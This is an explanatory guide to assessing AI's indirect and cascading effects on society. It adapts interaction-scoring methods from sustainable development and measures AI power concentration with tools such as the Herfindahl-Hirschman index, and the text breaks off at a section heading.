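# How to assess the indirect and cascading effects of AI on society

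## What indirect effects are and why methods from sustainable development apply

Indirect effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are changes in society that AI use causes through other changes. For example, if accounting firms use software for the routine work they used to give trainees, they save money immediately but may then hire fewer trainees. Ten years later, the profession may have too few people with enough experience to catch the software's mistakes, even though no firm intended this shortage or could have caused it alone. Assessing these effects means working out which changes are likely to lead to which others, how strongly and how soon, early enough for governments, companies and citizens to act.

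Technology assessment goes back to the late 1960s. Joe Coates, who led a research program on it at the US National Science Foundation, defined it in 1976 as the study of a technology's effects on society, especially those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". *Technology Assessment*, by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), still uses that definition. Porter's article, also called *Technology Assessment*, sets out Coates's example of television in six steps. People had entertainment at home, so they went out less to clubs and bars. Neighbors then knew each other less well and found it harder to unite over common problems. Family members relied more on each other for company, couples could not meet the demands this put on them, and some divorced.

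Porter calls the exercise semi-serious, which makes sense given how easily a long chain can fail. If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. Long chains are useful for identifying possible effects but unreliable for predicting them, which is why IAIA describes the aim as early warning.

### Three steps in a job market

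On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, gave some of its workers an AI tool that writes a cover letter at one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analyzed more than five million letters, measuring how closely each letter's keywords matched the job post. They compared workers with and without the tool, before and after the launch, and found that letters from workers with access became more tailored. This is a first-order effect, a change that AI use causes directly, with no other assessed change in between.

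Employers used to learn something about a worker from a tailored letter, because it took effort to write. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. This is a second-order effect, a change caused by a first-order effect. The drop began in the first month and extended to letters written without the tool, so workers who never used it also lost some of the benefit of tailoring. Employers then relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past jobs on the site, and the correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

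Those three changes form a cascade, in which each change causes the next. A further effect on newcomers is plausible, since they have no past jobs to show, but Cui and colleagues only suggest it. The evidence is stronger for the first link, which is supported by a comparison between workers with and without access to the tool. The later links rest mostly on before-and-after correlations, which may also reflect OpenAI's release of GPT-4 only a month before the tool appeared.

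A systemic effect is a change in how a whole market, institution or society works, arising from many interacting changes. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for one on the same website. They built a model of the market from data that predate AI writing tools, then simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Cui and colleagues, who studied the real market for about five months after the launch, found no change in total hiring or wages. The two results can be partly reconciled, because workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters and the total number of hires can stay level while the people hired change. Still, the systemic effect is a plausible projection that nobody has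 yet observed.

Whether an effect is first-order or second-order depends on what the assessor includes. If the assessor adds "time spent writing a letter" to the list, tailoring moves from first-order to second-order, because the saved time now comes before it. An effect's order describes its place in a particular map, not its size.

### What tests of one model or one product leave out

Testing the letter-writing tool would not have revealed any of this. The tool did what its makers intended, and there is weak evidence that access raised a worker's own chance of a callback. The trouble arose because everyone had tailored letters at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) states more generally that good effects on the parts of a system need not add up to good effects on the whole, and that nobody can deduce how the whole will behave by studying each part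 separately.

Most evaluation of AI nevertheless concerns the parts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, which a developer can often test without knowing how anyone will use the model. Even on these, developers reported little. The review excluded trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people deploy a model and cannot be determined by testing it before release.

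Even assessing a product where an organization uses it can miss harm that accumulates across organizations. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that bought their screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation with the same algorithms, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the employers' decisions had been independent. An auditor inside any one of these companies could not have noticed the pattern because it exists only across companies. The data stop in 2022 and cover a single vendor that screens people with online games, so the size of the effect in today's job market is unknown.

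This problem first appeared in finance, where bank failures in the 1930s spread from one institution to the next. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that decades of financial research have traced systemic risk to the interactions between institutions. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create such risk: one model on which many services rely, several models that fail together, a model inside a large platform, and a model inside an institution such as a police force. Testing a model on its own covers at most part of the first level.

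### The two outcomes of most concern

Power concentration is the gathering of economic or political power in few hands. The most capable AI systems require computing resources that only a handful of organizations have, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, draws on earlier work on large firms to describe a loop in which economic power can bring political power, which then protects the economic power. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% named power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. The power centralization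 category also included the unfair distribution of benefits, so the figure overstates worry about power itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

Loss of human agency means that people become less able to make informed choices and act on them, whether alone or together through markets, elections and public bodies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that human influence over key societal systems could also erode through ordinary, incremental adoption. This can happen without any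 AI system misbehaving, a point Grey and Segerie (2025) make about systemic risks generally in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Loss of agency differs from concentration of power because decisions may pass to automated processes that nobody really steers, rather than to a particular person or group. It can still help power concentrate, because people who have stopped checking decisions are less able to contest who makes them.

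### How development planners came to study interactions

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals divided into 169 targets for 2030, on subjects from hunger to the oceans. In the founding document, they called the goals "integrated and indivisible" but did not specify how progress on one would affect the rest. This mattered because separate ministries plan for energy, health and farming, and a government that worked through the targets one by one could easily undo its own progress. For example, coal plants bring electricity to more homes but worsen climate change.

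Måns Nilsson, a policy researcher at the Stockholm Environment Institute, described a remedy in an interview with Trimmer (2016), in *Q&A*. Planners take the goals two at a time and rate how much progress on one helps or hinders the other, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The score depends on the direction of influence. Nilsson rated the effect of modern energy on health +1 or +2, since clinics need power and smoky stoves kill millions of people. The reverse gets 0 because better health does little for energy supply.

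Analysts can trace chains of effects by linking ratings end to end. For example, electric light lets children study in the evening, and an educated workforce makes it easier to deliver energy. A planner who looked at the rating for only one of these effects would not see that energy access can, after some years, help to sustain itself.

In *A guide to SDG interactions*, Griggs, Nilsson and colleagues (2017) applied the scale to four goals and their links with the others. Of 316 interactions between targets, they judged 238 positive, 66 negative and 12 neutral. This is encouraging for the SDGs, but the guide covers about 1% of the 28,392 directed pairs among all 169 targets. The ratings are also expert judgments, and Nilsson conceded to Trimmer that the framework's usefulness "depends totally" on the empirical evidence people bring to it.

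### What carries over to AI and what does not

The same procedure applies to AI. Labor economists, teachers, competition lawyers and election officials each know how AI affects their own field, but few of them know how it affects the others. Together they can answer a narrow question about one pair, such as what happens to the supply of skill if firms hire fewer juniors. Collecting the answers in one table gives an overview that no single specialist had. As in sustainable development, the ratings depend on local conditions, so one country cannot simply use another's.

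Governments adopted the list of SDG targets at the United Nations, but nobody has agreed on a comparable list of AI's effects. Saeri and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks, but it covers only harms. Reuel and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of social impacts. An AI assessor therefore has to choose which effects go into the table and defend that choice, since the results cannot include an effect that was left out.

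The governments behind the SDGs want to meet all the targets, so a positive score is good news. In an assessment of AI, a positive score means only that a rise in one variable causes another to rise. A variable is anything in the assessment that can rise or fall, such as human skill. For example, the score is positive if a firm's market share increases its political influence, though most citizens would not welcome that. Often an effect is not simply good or bad. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the less able freelancers got more work, and employers were very slightly better off.

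Each SDG target also has official indicators, which are measurable quantities used to track a variable. Most effects of AI have none, so the assessor has to choose a proxy, and reasonable people choose different ones. To measure how well cover letters were tailored to jobs, Cui and colleagues used shared keywords, while Galdin and Silbert had a language model judge the fit.

The largest difference may be speed. The SDGs run for fifteen years, and most of what they track changes over years. The web took about fifteen years to reach a billion users, according to the United Nations panel, and ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. The panel describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may get evidence of an effect only when it is too late to act on it. A table of scores for AI needs a date and a plan for revising it. It will also include effects that happen at very different speeds, because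 a hiring signal can become unreliable in a month while a profession's skills take years to fade.

Scores based on a disputed list and thin evidence risk seeming more precise than they are, and the risk grows with every further calculation. But officials who regulate AI already make assumptions about how its effects combine, usually without writing them down, and a written score at least gives critics something to challenge. Nilsson defended the SDG scale on similar practical grounds, arguing that policymakers rarely wait for an elaborate quantitative model.

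### The order of steps

Porter's scheme for technology assessment starts by bounding the study and describing the technology and its surroundings. It then asks what might result, how much of it is likely and why it matters, before turning to policy options and communication. With the SDG methods in the middle, an assessment of AI runs as follows:

1. Set the boundary and choose the variables.
2. Choose indicators, above all for power concentration and for people's influence over decisions.
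3. Score how each variable acts on each of the others.
4. Calculate the indirect effects from the scores.
5. Find which combinations of changes can persist together.
6. Add time, including delays and feedback loops, which are chains of influence that return to the variable where they began.
7. Test the scores against data and against other methods.
8. Report the results to those who must act on them, some of whom have legal duties to do so, and use them in decisions.

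Porter advises assessors to repeat steps as needed and to start talking to the people affected while still setting the boundary. If the data in step 7 contradict a score, the assessor goes back to step 3 and reruns the later calculations.

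## Setting the boundary and choosing which effects to assess

AI affects so many things that an assessor who tried to study all of them would never finish. Assessors usually limit the work by starting from a decision that somebody has to make. In a hypothetical case, a democracy buys most of its AI from a few foreign companies, and its law requires a person to approve every decision on a welfare claim, a loan or a job application. The government is considering dropping that rule and letting AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, decide routine cases alone. Some effects are clearly relevant to that decision, such as whether anyone can still explain why a claim failed. The assessor can ignore others, such as AI's effect on film-making.

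The place matters because the same change can help in one country and hurt in another. In *SDG Synergies*, Weitz, Carlsen and Trimmer (2019) note that restoring rivers and lakes supports several other goals but may hold back renewable energy in a country that depends on hydropower. For this reason *Participatory Systems Mapping* (2020), a workshop guide from the British research center CECAN, recommends choosing a specific place and period that the participants know well.

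The time horizon should be long enough for the slowest important effect to appear. Saeri and colleagues chose five years for their survey of AI experts, which is short enough to judge from visible trends but long enough for AI to improve sharply. Five years is too short for the invented country, because many caseworkers who learned the job before the agents arrived would still be there to catch mistakes. Over ten years, a good part of them would leave. The drawback of a longer horizon is that nobody knows what AI will be able to do by the end of it.

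So the assessor has to assume a level of AI use and write it down. For example, the assessor might assume that agents now decide 10% of routine cases in the country's government and large firms, mostly in areas the rule does not cover, and that they would decide 50% in ten years if the rule were removed. Without a stated level, one expert may picture a program that drafts letters and another a ministry with hardly any caseworkers, and their scores would not be comparable. Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem. They asked experts to imagine "pragmatic" efforts to reduce risk without specifying them, and they acknowledge that different experts may have had different policies in mind.

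The last choice is which alternative to compare the policy with. Guidance from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2020) treats a policy's impact as the difference between the world with the policy and the world without it, and calls the latter the counterfactual. The counterfactual is rarely the same as today's world. If the invented country kept its rule, agents would still spread in the areas the rule does not cover, say to 20% of routine cases. Dropping the rule would then add 30 percentage points. An assessor who compared the future with the present would count 40, and so attribute to the government ten points of change that would have happened anyway.

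### Finding candidate effects

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971. A group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet, asks what necessarily goes with it, and writes each answer at the end of a spoke. The leader then tells the group to forget the middle and name the likely impacts of each answer, which form a second ring (Glenn, 2021, *The Futures Wheel*). In the invented country, "agents decide welfare claims" might lead to "fewer caseworkers" and "faster payments" in the first ring, and "fewer caseworkers" might lead to "fewer people who know the rules" in the second.

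The wheel costs almost nothing and helps people think past the obvious effects. Bengston (2015), writing for the US Forest Service, argues that second- and third-order consequences often contain surprises and may be the most important ones. The wheel can also expose contradictions. A consultant drew one up for the US National Security Agency about its growing software costs, and the second-order effects included both "more control" and "less control", because they followed from different first-order effects. Glenn rightly counts this as a possible strength, so an assessor who finds opposite effects on the same thing should keep both.

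Glenn also acknowledges that a group can mistake correlation for cause, and that the drawing makes it unclear how likely each effect is and when it would happen. Undisciplined groups produce what he calls "intellectual spaghetti". One remedy is to include an effect only if everyone finds it plausible, but a single skeptic can then exclude an unlikely effect that would matter a great deal.

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues had language models fill in the wheel for four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted death. For each use, six simulated participants, with attitudes from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked separately through three rounds. The researchers repeated this 30 times. An average run on the toy produced 86 consequences, of which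 27 remained after the software kept only the risks and removed duplicates. An average run on the griefbot produced 110, of which 47 remained.

Human experts who filled in the wheel unaided listed only 7 to 17 risks per use. Other experts, acting as raters, judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, compared with 12% to 43% of the risks people found, apart from one set at 100%. Part of that gap may come from wording, since the researchers had given the simulated participants a definition of systemic consequences drawn from EU rules, and the raters also used the EU's definition. The raters considered the risks people found more likely and more severe.

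The simulated participants also missed environmental risks entirely, although *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes many. One is the rebound effect, in which people use a more efficient technology so much more that the savings shrink or disappear. The simulation used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but in a trial the larger GPT-5 had almost the same gap, even though it produced about 50% more consequences. The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, who added 19 risks that the software had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and no adult ever heard of it.

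People discussing AI's effects in a group have a different difficulty, which is keeping their attention on the indirect ones. Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I.* reports on two and a half days of discussion in Hawaii in August 2024 among people from technology, universities, philanthropy and the arts. As a warm-up, they traced the later effects of older inventions, including home air conditioning and the washing machine, without much trouble. When they turned to AI, they felt the "gravitational pull" of first-order effects and spent much of their time on present harms. This is unsurprising, because tracing effects that have already happened relies more on memory than on foresight.

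The workshop grouped its ideas under five themes: development and competition, labor, education and trust, democracy and human connection, and art. Some of the ideas were chains of effects. The best is the "Last Masters" problem, the same loss of future experts as in the accounting firm example. But the report gives no estimate of how likely or how strong any effect is, and Aspen Digital concedes that the conversation was largely negative.

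The Delphi method supplies such estimates. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three. For each of 24 risks, those who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy.

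On average, the panelists gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments added no further protections against AI risks, and 11% if they made pragmatic efforts. These figures are the panelists' judgments and may well be too high. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that experts in a field often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

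The bigger limitation for assessing cascades is that this Delphi study ranked an existing list of risks. It did not look for new effects, covered no benefits, and rated each risk separately, although Saeri and colleagues recognize that some of them interact. It may also underrate slow change. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts named their greatest concerns but twentieth when they rated severity, and the researchers suspect that people can picture a sudden security disaster more easily than a gradual social shift. An assessor who kept only the risks rated most severe would probably leave out the loss of human skill.

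A Delphi study can also aim to map disagreement. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds and let new people join for the second, because they wanted a range of views more than a consensus. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel were especially concerned about concentration of power. This risk ranked near the top in two differently designed surveys, which is a fair reason to include it, though few of Ojanen and colleagues' panelists came from industry.

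None of these methods is enough alone, and the order matters. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using software for breadth and people for judgment, but warn that ready-made suggestions can narrow what people think of. It is therefore safer to have people who know the place draw their own wheel first, then use simulated participants to look for gaps, and finally ask a wider panel which effects are plausible.

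### From a long list to variables

The result is a list of sentences, but a table of scores needs variables, which can rise or fall. "Last Masters" cannot, so it has to be restated as something like "the number of people who can do the work without AI". CECAN also allows variables that are hard to measure, such as attitudes, as long as it makes sense to speak of more or less of them.

Many candidate effects are whole cascades. One risk that the simulated participants found for the toy is that weaker critical thinking among young people leads to less innovation and less democratic participation. This risk contains three variables and two links, and the links belong in the scores. The rebound effect is also a link, from efficiency to total use. Schön and colleagues similarly distinguish the conditions behind environmental harm from the mechanisms that amplify it and the resulting impacts.

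The next step is to merge duplicates, some of which software can miss. After software had removed duplicates from the toy's risks, the published list still contained a decline in critical thinking, underdeveloped analytical skills and poor critical reasoning as three separate items. If AI use were given a score of −2 for its effect on each, its total would include −6 for what is essentially one effect.

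The opposite mistake is to combine variables that can change independently. Saeri and colleagues did this by putting power centralization and unfairly shared benefits in one category. A government could tax a monopoly heavily and distribute the money, which would spread the benefits but leave the power concentrated. If it is easy to imagine one variable rising while the other falls, they should stay separate.

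CECAN also warns against drawing an arrow straight from A to C when A affects C only through B, because that counts the same effect twice. The group should draw the direct arrow only if A also affects C through a separate process.

Finally, the assessor checks what is missing from the chosen effects. Weitz and colleagues give one possible rule for narrowing the SDG targets to a workable set, which is to keep at least one target from each of the 17 goals. For AI, an assessor can instead check the effects against six headings common among futurists (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) and at least explain any that are empty. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, people using the wheel named no political or economic risks.

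The number of variables to keep depends mostly on the labor of scoring them. Each of n variables can act on the n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to score. The table is based on an assumed two minutes per pair.

| Variables | Calculation | Ordered pairs | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 4 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 34 | 34 × 33 | 1,122 | about 37 hours |
| 169 | 169 × 168 | 28,392 | about 946 hours |

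The middle row matches the size of a Swedish study of the SDGs, and the last row covers all the SDG targets. The Stockholm Environment Institute, which developed the method, admits that filling in the table can be tedious and that there is no shortcut. Weitz and colleagues consider 20 to 40 targets workable, while CECAN suggests starting with no more than 20 factors and keeping the others for later. Each new variable has to be scored in both directions against every existing one, so a sixth adds 10 pairs and a thirty-fifth adds 68. But in a short list, each variable has to cover more and can hide differences within it.

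### What one missing benefit does

Assessors are most likely to leave out benefits, because most of the sources they would consult are lists of risks. Suppose a welfare office uses the scale from −3 to +3 to score the effects of letting AI agents decide claims. It gives −2 for caseworkers' knowledge of the rules, −1 for claimants' chances of speaking to a person and +3 for the speed of payment. The scores add up to zero, but if nobody had listed speed, the total would be −3 and the agents would look harmful.

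Leaving out a variable also removes every chain that passes through it. Faster payments might mean fewer complaints, which would give staff more time to review difficult cases. Less knowledge of the rules makes those reviews worse. With both chains in the table, the indirect effect on the quality of review could be good or bad, but if payment speed is left out, only the harmful chain remains. The table also loses any feedback loop through speed and any lasting combination of changes that depends on it. Testing the scores against data would not reveal the problem, since every score in the table could be correct.

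The choice of which effects to assess can easily decide the answer in advance. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, the software set aside consequences it classified as benefits or as unclear, which removed 54 of the 86 consequences in an average run on the toy. That was reasonable for a study of risks, but anyone who used the remaining list to judge whether the toy was good for children would be ignoring the benefits the software had found.

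### Five variables for the invented country

Five variables are few enough to follow by hand. Each describes the invented country over the next ten years.

| Variable | What it means |
|---|---|
| AI delegation | The share of routine decisions in government and large firms that AI agents make without a person's approval |
| Competition among AI providers | How easily customers can choose between independent providers and switch from one to another |
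| Human skill | How well people in the workforce can do, and check, the work that agents now do |
| Worker bargaining power | How far workers can obtain better pay and conditions, alone or together |
| Oversight capacity | How well regulators, courts and auditors can find and correct bad decisions by agents |

The list leaves out power concentration and loss of human agency because both are outcomes the assessor wants to explain. Weak competition and weak bargaining power would be signs of concentration, and falling skill and oversight would suggest that people are losing influence over decisions. Human skill and oversight capacity come closest to overlapping, since auditors need skill. But the country could give its auditors new legal powers while skill in the wider workforce declined, so the two effects pass the check and stay separate.

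The last four variables are worded so that more is better, which means a negative score on any of them always indicates harm. If one were worded as "loss of skill", a negative score would indicate an improvement. More AI delegation is not assumed to be good or bad, because that is what the government wants to find out.

"More is better" is still a judgment, and people could dispute it for competition. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems to get ahead, among the five most severe risks. The competition variable here covers only customers' freedom to choose and switch, so an assessor who also worried about a race would have to add it as a separate variable.

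The list also leaves out the speed and cost of public services, which are probably the government's main reasons for wanting agents. An assessor can use the five variables to trace how delegation shifts power and influence in the country, but the totals will make delegation look worse than a full account would. Before deciding whether to drop the rule, the government would need to add at least the speed and cost of services as a sixth variable, which requires ten more scores.

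## Measuring whether AI concentrates power

A company can gain power from AI by taking a large market share, by controlling something others need and cannot get elsewhere, by influencing the rules, or because nobody can stop it. Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favors, "including over the resistance of others". All four can contribute to that ability, but they need separate measures because a company can have one without the others.

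Market share is an incomplete measure of power. A supplier that sells 60% of the AI agents in the invented country has little hold over its customers if they can move to a rival within a week. A firm that makes one minor component of AI chips might earn a tiny part of the industry's revenue and still be able to halt production by refusing to sell. An association of small developers could get a law rewritten even if none of its members has much of the market. The ability to act unchecked depends largely on other people, such as judges, auditors and journalists. A dominant company that has to obey court orders has less of this ability than a small contractor whose welfare decisions nobody reviews.

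### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Market share is the easiest of the four to measure. The usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the calculation is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single firm would score 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the first market, with 40% of the sales, contributes more than half of that market's score of 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, and for that market the number is 3.3.

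According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800 points, and highly concentrated if it is higher. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 points.

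The arithmetic is simple. It is much harder to decide where the market ends and what the firms are supposed to have shares of.

### How the definition changes the result

The chokepoint study *Artificial Intelligence* calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry as of July 2026. For computing capacity, the research group Epoch AI separately estimates who owns the chips and who uses them. Most of the scores below are minimums, because sources rarely list every small firm. The cloud score, for example, adds up only the squares of Amazon's 29%, Microsoft's 20% and Google's 13% market shares, which the trade publication Channel Dive reported for the third quarter of 2025.

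| What the holders have shares of | Holders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | Firms | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | Firms | at least 8,100 |
| AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | Firms | at least 6,889 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 4,174 |
| Computing capacity used by five leading AI labs | Those five labs | about 2,220 |
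| Cloud services revenue | Firms | at least 1,410 |
| World AI computing capacity, by owner | Firms | at least 1,150 |
| World AI computing capacity, by user | Firms | at least 325 |
| Use of models on one routing platform | Firms | at least 1,149 |
| Leading models released in 2025, by developer | Firms | about 490 |
| Leading models released in 2025, by developer's country | Countries | at least 4,000 |

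The score for chip sales follows from Nvidia's share, which Stead and Hobbs put at 83% in the first quarter of 2026. The market for every step of chipmaking in the table is far above the US threshold.

The concentration of computing capacity is less clear because it depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five labs in December 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). If these labs are the whole market, it is highly concentrated. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, so the five labs use less than 40% of it, and counting the rest lowers the concentration score to roughly a seventh of its five-lab value. The narrow definition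 is better for assessing who can train the most capable models, and the broad one for assessing who can run AI at all.

Companies rank differently again by how much computing capacity they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest US owners had 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users but own very little. They rent from other companies, some of which compete with them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from xAI, a rival developer. Owners and tenants have different kinds of control, since an owner can refuse to renew a lease and the tenant decides what to train.

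Both kinds may be concentrating. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's capacity and that their capacity keeps growing a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, but the labs' share of world capacity is useful to track.

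For models, the choice between measuring firms and measuring countries matters most. The 164 leading models from 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence*'s sample came from many developers, but Chinese organizations released 79 of them and American organizations 68. The study's headline figure for countries is higher, 5,539 for 2026, but it rests on only 23 models. Its usage score comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Customers of such a service are probably unusually willing to switch models, so the score may understate how concentrated the market is for everyone else.

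Even for chips, changing the unit of measurement can change the result from concentrated to unconcentrated. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 public documents, then calculated each company's share of those relationships. For computing and hardware, the result was equivalent to an HHI of 540, which would count as unconcentrated. This method counts a large deal the same as a small one, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher score. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging but is not among the 15 organizations with the most relationships. It does rank first when they order organizations by how far upstream they are, meaning how strongly their position leans toward supplying others.

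Their measures of change also conflict. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all shares are equal) to 1 (one holder has everything), has risen since the end of 2023, and Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing. But the equivalent number of equal firms has also risen, which suggests less concentration. Both can rise when many small companies join a network that already has a few very large ones.

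AI applications form several markets, and one can be much more concentrated than overall spending suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that five suppliers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of all spending on AI agents in the example country. The HHI for all agents is then 2,250. If one supplier's agents decide 80% of welfare claims and another's decide the rest, the HHI for welfare is 6,800. The welfare figure is the relevant one for claimants, because they cannot turn to an agent that only insurers have bought.

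AI applications may also concentrate markets other than their own. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) finds that AI systems' citations are more concentrated among news outlets than ordinary web traffic is. The gap appears among both the top 10 and the top 30 outlets, though it is smaller among the top 30. Both measures cover the same outlets, so the choice of sample cannot explain the difference. The finding does not yet show that AI has narrowed what people read, which also depends on how many of them rely on AI for news.

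### Chokepoints and falling prices

A chokepoint is a step in production that buyers cannot avoid and that very few suppliers control. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that concentration rises steeply from models and cloud services back to chips and minerals. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives gallium a concentration score of 9,804. Part of this rise comes from a change of unit, because the study scores minerals by country and most other layers by firm. But that change doesn't explain the rise from models to memory, packaging and lithography, since all of those scores are for firms.

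The study also explains that a chokepoint can do harm by cutting off supply, even when the input's price hardly matters. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only about 1%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, but a manufacturer cannot make the chip without it. In 2023 China began requiring licenses to export gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

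Governments can change some of these positions. China has about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt, so the concentration comes from refineries, not geology. Other countries could build their own refineries, although this takes years and established producers can undercut newcomers until they fail.

The market for AI models, by contrast, shows signs of growing competition. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. A company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to cut prices so fast. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price also rose from two to eight over three years, and developers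 typically stay in that group for only a few months.

This is strong evidence that no developer yet controls the model market, but weaker evidence of what customers pay. The OECD measures the price per token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If an agent needed ten times as many tokens, the task would cost twice as much even after an 80% price cut. The OECD also warns that firms that own cloud services, models and the products built on them can favor their own products while prices fall.

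The two sets of findings are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. Dozens of developers can compete hard on price while all depending on one maker of lithography machines.

### The dispute over concentration and power

Many economists object to using market concentration as a measure of power, and *Artificial Intelligence* presents their case fairly. A market may become concentrated because an efficient firm wins customers, which is often good for buyers. National figures can also mislead. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Both can happen when a national chain opens in a town that had only one shop.

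The index also does not capture firms' structural positions or coalitions, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) notes. For example, if three firms have 45, 45 and 10% of the votes in a standards body, any two of them can form a coalition that settles a decision, so the smallest firm has as much voting power as either of the others.

According to the study, its upstream layers avoid the problem of market definition because each is a single step that buyers have few or no ways around. Whoever controls such a step can deny the input to everyone who needs it. This is convincing for packaging and gallium, but it establishes only leverage over supply, not who holds that leverage (the Chinese state imposed the gallium ban, not the refiners) or whether the holder can also escape regulators and courts. The economists' objection still applies to models and cloud services, where buyers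 have alternatives.

Low concentration could also be risky. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that powerful capabilities may be hard for anyone to monitor when they are widely available.

Market data may not show the most worrying route to unchecked power. Stead and Hobbs observe that rulers and company heads have always needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could replace those people. Today, a minister in the invented country who wanted to stop paying claims from a disfavored group would need hundreds of caseworkers to go along with it. If AI agents decided the claims, the minister might need only the few people who control the software, even if ten suppliers shared the market equally.

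### The AI Power Disparity Index

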